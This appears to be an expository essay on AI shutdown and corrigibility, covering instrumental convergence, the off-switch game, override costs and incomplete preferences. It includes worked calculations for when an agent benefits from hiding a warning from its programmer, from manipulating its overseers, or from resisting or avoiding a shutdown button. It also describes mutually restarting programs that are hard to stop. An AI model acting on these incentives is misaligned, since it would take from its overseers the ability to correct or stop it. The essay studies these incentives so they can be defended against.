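Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence argument relies only on means-rationality. Suppose an agent abandons its goal on Monday and does nothing about it on Tuesday. On Monday it hasn't yet failed to achieve the goal, and by Tuesday it no longer has the goal. In their view, it therefore never fails to take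 a required means to a goal it has.

In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. The paper claims only that giving up the goal isn't irrational.

One critic in that discussion replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she decides not to press it, the critic argues, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be. Southan, Ward and Semler had answered this kind of objection by arguing that any failure comes only after the goal is gone. The critic responds that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means, and pressing the button is one of them, whenever the failure would come.

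The critic seems right about Marian, if wanting a blue wall means choosing whatever makes a blue wall more likely. But an agent could have a goal in a weaker sense. Another commenter imagines an agent with two possible actions. Both make ten paperclips now, but one also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that cares only about the next step has no reason to prefer either action, while one that wants as many paperclips as possible over its lifetime will avoid the change.

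We can write the difference between two kinds of far-sighted agent as

- the expected sum of V₀(sₜ) over all future times t
- the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ) over all future times t

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t, V₀ is the agent's present standard for judging it, and Vₜ is the standard the agent will have at that time. An agent that maximizes the sum with V₀ has a reason to protect its goal. One that maximizes the sum with Vₜ has a reason to adopt a goal that is very easy to satisfy.

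So having a goal doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to preserve it. The agent must also judge the future by its present goal. One commenter expects developers to build AIs that do this, because people do it and current models seem to do it somewhat. Southan finds this plausible, but points out that it concerns only the AIs people are likely to build, whereas the convergence thesis is supposed to cover any rational agent. That matters for the thesis, but the practical danger depends on which AIs people build.

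A coding agent that aims to do what the programmer asks may have no reason to resist a changed instruction, since following the new one serves the same goal. In the goal-reversal test, even the models that kept buying for profit may only have been continuing a pattern.

### The cost of a possible override

An agent may have a reason to reduce people's control even if nobody has yet decided to correct it. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that the mere possibility of an override lowers how much of its goal an agent can expect to achieve. In the simplest case,

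expected achievement = X − vL

X is what the agent would achieve if nobody intervened, v is the probability that someone will, and L is the average loss if they do. Suppose the agent would make 100 repairs without interference, and there is a 10 percent chance of an override that would reduce that number by 60. The agent can then expect to make 94 repairs. If the chance fell to 5 percent, it could expect to make 97.

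Clark acknowledges that the claim is close to true by definition once all its conditions are in place. Achieving the goal must require the agent to keep running with the same objective for some time. The agent's preferences must rank every pair of outcomes and meet the other standard requirements for maximizing expected utility. The goal must not require the existence and welfare of the people who can override the agent. The comparison also holds fixed people's power to intervene, the resources they supply, and how much an intervention would harm the goal.

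The most doubtful condition for a coding agent is that its goal is "settled". Clark means that the agent doesn't expect an override to help it, either by showing what its goal should be or by catching its mistakes. Suppose half the programmer's overrides would reduce the agent's total by 60 repairs, and the other half would prevent mistakes that would reduce it by 80. An override would then add 10 repairs on average, so a 10 percent chance of one would raise the agent's expected total from 100 to 101, giving it a reason to keep the override working.

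Even when all the conditions hold, Clark claims only that the agent has an incentive, because acting on it might cost too much. Suppose the agent could hide a warning from the programmer. If this worked, it would recover 4 of the 6 repairs it expects to lose. Hiding the warning would cost it 1 repair's worth of effort, and discovery would make an override certain, raising its expected loss from 6 to 60. With even odds of success and discovery, hiding the warning is worth

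0.5 × 4 − 1 − 0.5 × 54 = −26

and the agent does better to comply. With a 98 percent chance of success and a 2 percent chance of discovery, it is worth 0.98 × 4 − 1 − 0.02 × 54 = 1.84, and the agent has a reason to do it.

Clark also argues that a benevolent goal wouldn't remove the incentive. An agent that values human welfare has no reason to get rid of people, but it might still manipulate its overseers into never using the override. The harm counts for very little if the agent's goal is the sum of everyone's welfare and manipulation harms only the people manipulated. Clark assumes about 20,000 overseers in a world of 8.1 billion people, or roughly 2.5 in a million, so the harm would deter manipulation only when the agent stood to gain less than about that share of its goal. The argument fails if losing control over the AI harms everyone it governs, because the harm then grows with the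 population.

### Making correction acceptable

A corrigible agent accepts correction and doesn't work against it. Soares and colleagues require such an agent to do more than stop when told. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it creates new agents. A thermostat doesn't obstruct anyone, but it falls short of this standard because it doesn't report a broken switch.

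The requirement about new agents matters for systems that restart their parts. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a goal recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents the goal gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. If a manager agent starts workers, and the workers start helpers, all of them have to accept correction.

One way to make an agent accept shutdown is to reward it for shutting down, but a reward of the wrong size gives it a reason to prevent or cause the shutdown. Suppose finishing the job is worth 10 to the agent. If shutting down when someone presses a shutdown button is worth only 4, the agent has a reason to prevent the press. If it is worth 15, the agent has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. At exactly 10, it has no reason to do either.

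Soares and colleagues discuss this kind of indifference as a partial solution. It keeps the agent from steering people toward or away from the button, but an agent that gains nothing from a working button has no reason to repair a broken one.

They are also skeptical of adding a penalty for deception. If the agent would still benefit from changing the programmers' minds, it has an incentive to look for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. They want to design an agent without that incentive.

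### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent with a positive reason to keep its off switch. The agent aims to do what benefits a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the coding agent has an edit in mind that is worth +10 to the programmer with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the agent makes the edit at once, the expected value is

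0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent waits, and the programmer reliably approves good edits and vetoes bad ones, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent gains 4 by waiting because the programmer's veto removes the bad cases.

The gain disappears if the agent is certain that the edit is good, since acting and waiting are then both worth 10. It can also disappear if the programmer makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, but a fixed error rate makes the arithmetic simpler:

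| Agent's confidence that the edit is good | Act at once | Wait for a reliable programmer | Wait for one who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In this example, an agent that thinks the edit is more likely good than bad should wait only if the programmer's error rate is lower than the chance that the edit is bad. The 60-percent agent should wait if the programmer is wrong less than 40 percent of the time, and the 95-percent agent only if the programmer is wrong less than 5 percent of the time. This is reasonable if the agent's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident agent could stop waiting even when its programmer is reliable enough that it should wait.

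Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows the agent any beliefs about the value of the action, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) allows it information that the person lacks. Suppose the agent has read an error log that shows why a strange-looking edit is necessary, but can't show the log to the programmer. A sensible programmer might veto the edit, so the agent would have a reason not to ask.

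The agent's uncertainty also has to be about the goal itself, not just about how to achieve it. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose formula tells it to maximize people's inner satisfaction but leaves it unsure what produces satisfaction. It would study whether drugs work, and might resist people who tried to stop it from handing them out, because its uncertainty about drugs gives it no reason to doubt the formula.

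Ark doesn't depend on such incentives, because its approval step prevents the model from acting immediately. This protection works only if none of Ark's other tools can change the files.

### No preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one to the other nor considers them equally good.

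Having no preference differs from being indifferent in how an agent responds when one outcome improves slightly. If an agent considers stopping after one hour and stopping after three hours equally good, one extra repair in the longer run will make it prefer that run. If it has no preference between runs of different lengths, it still won't have one after the extra repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* uses the same test to distinguish equally good options from ones we can't compare.

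Thornley's agent still has preferences between runs of the same length, so it can do useful work. For example, it prefers a one-hour run with five repairs to a one-hour run with three. Suppose that blocking the off switch takes effort, so the agent would complete one fewer repair however long the run lasted. Blocking the switch would make a three-hour run more likely, but the agent doesn't prefer longer runs, and it would do worse at every length. It therefore has a reason not to block the switch. Such an agent doesn't meet one of the conditions of Clark's argument, and Clark accepts that the argument doesn't apply to it.

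One objection is that an agent with incomplete preferences can make a series of choices that leaves it worse off. Suppose the agent plans a one-hour run with five repairs. It switches to a three-hour run with twelve repairs, since it has no preference between the two. It then switches to a one-hour run with three repairs, again without a preference. It now has a plan it considers worse than its first.

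The agent could avoid this by remembering the options it has turned down and refusing anything worse than one of them. That would prevent the loss without making the agent prefer longer runs. But if developers reward agents for avoiding such losses, the agents might instead learn to rank runs of different lengths against each other, which could once more give them a reason to interfere with the button. The proposal also concerns when the agent stops, so it doesn't by itself make the agent accept a new goal while it keeps running.

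### Hard to stop without a goal

Error correction is enough for a system to undo a change that doesn't alter its reference value, and equifinality and ultrastability make this harder to prevent. Goal stability matters when people try to change the goal itself.

Deliberate resistance to a stop also requires foresight, so the stricter tests are relevant here. These tests change the effects of an agent's actions or its internal representation of the goal. An agent can pass them without being resistant, because it may be planning to do what the programmer asks, including stopping.

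A system can also fail all of these tests and still be hard to stop. Suppose two small programs each check once a minute that the other is running, and restart it if it isn't. Neither has a model of the world or a representation of a goal. If someone changed the restart command so that it deleted the other program, each would still run it. Yet if a programmer stops only one of them, the other restarts it within a minute. The programmer has to stop both before either can restart the other, or change the rule they follow.

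If one of these programs starts a coding agent, the combined system may also restore its own deleted files. A test of the agent's off switch should therefore include everything that can restart the agent or undo the programmer's changes. The programmer should stop the work halfway through, then check an hour later whether anything is running and whether the files have changed.
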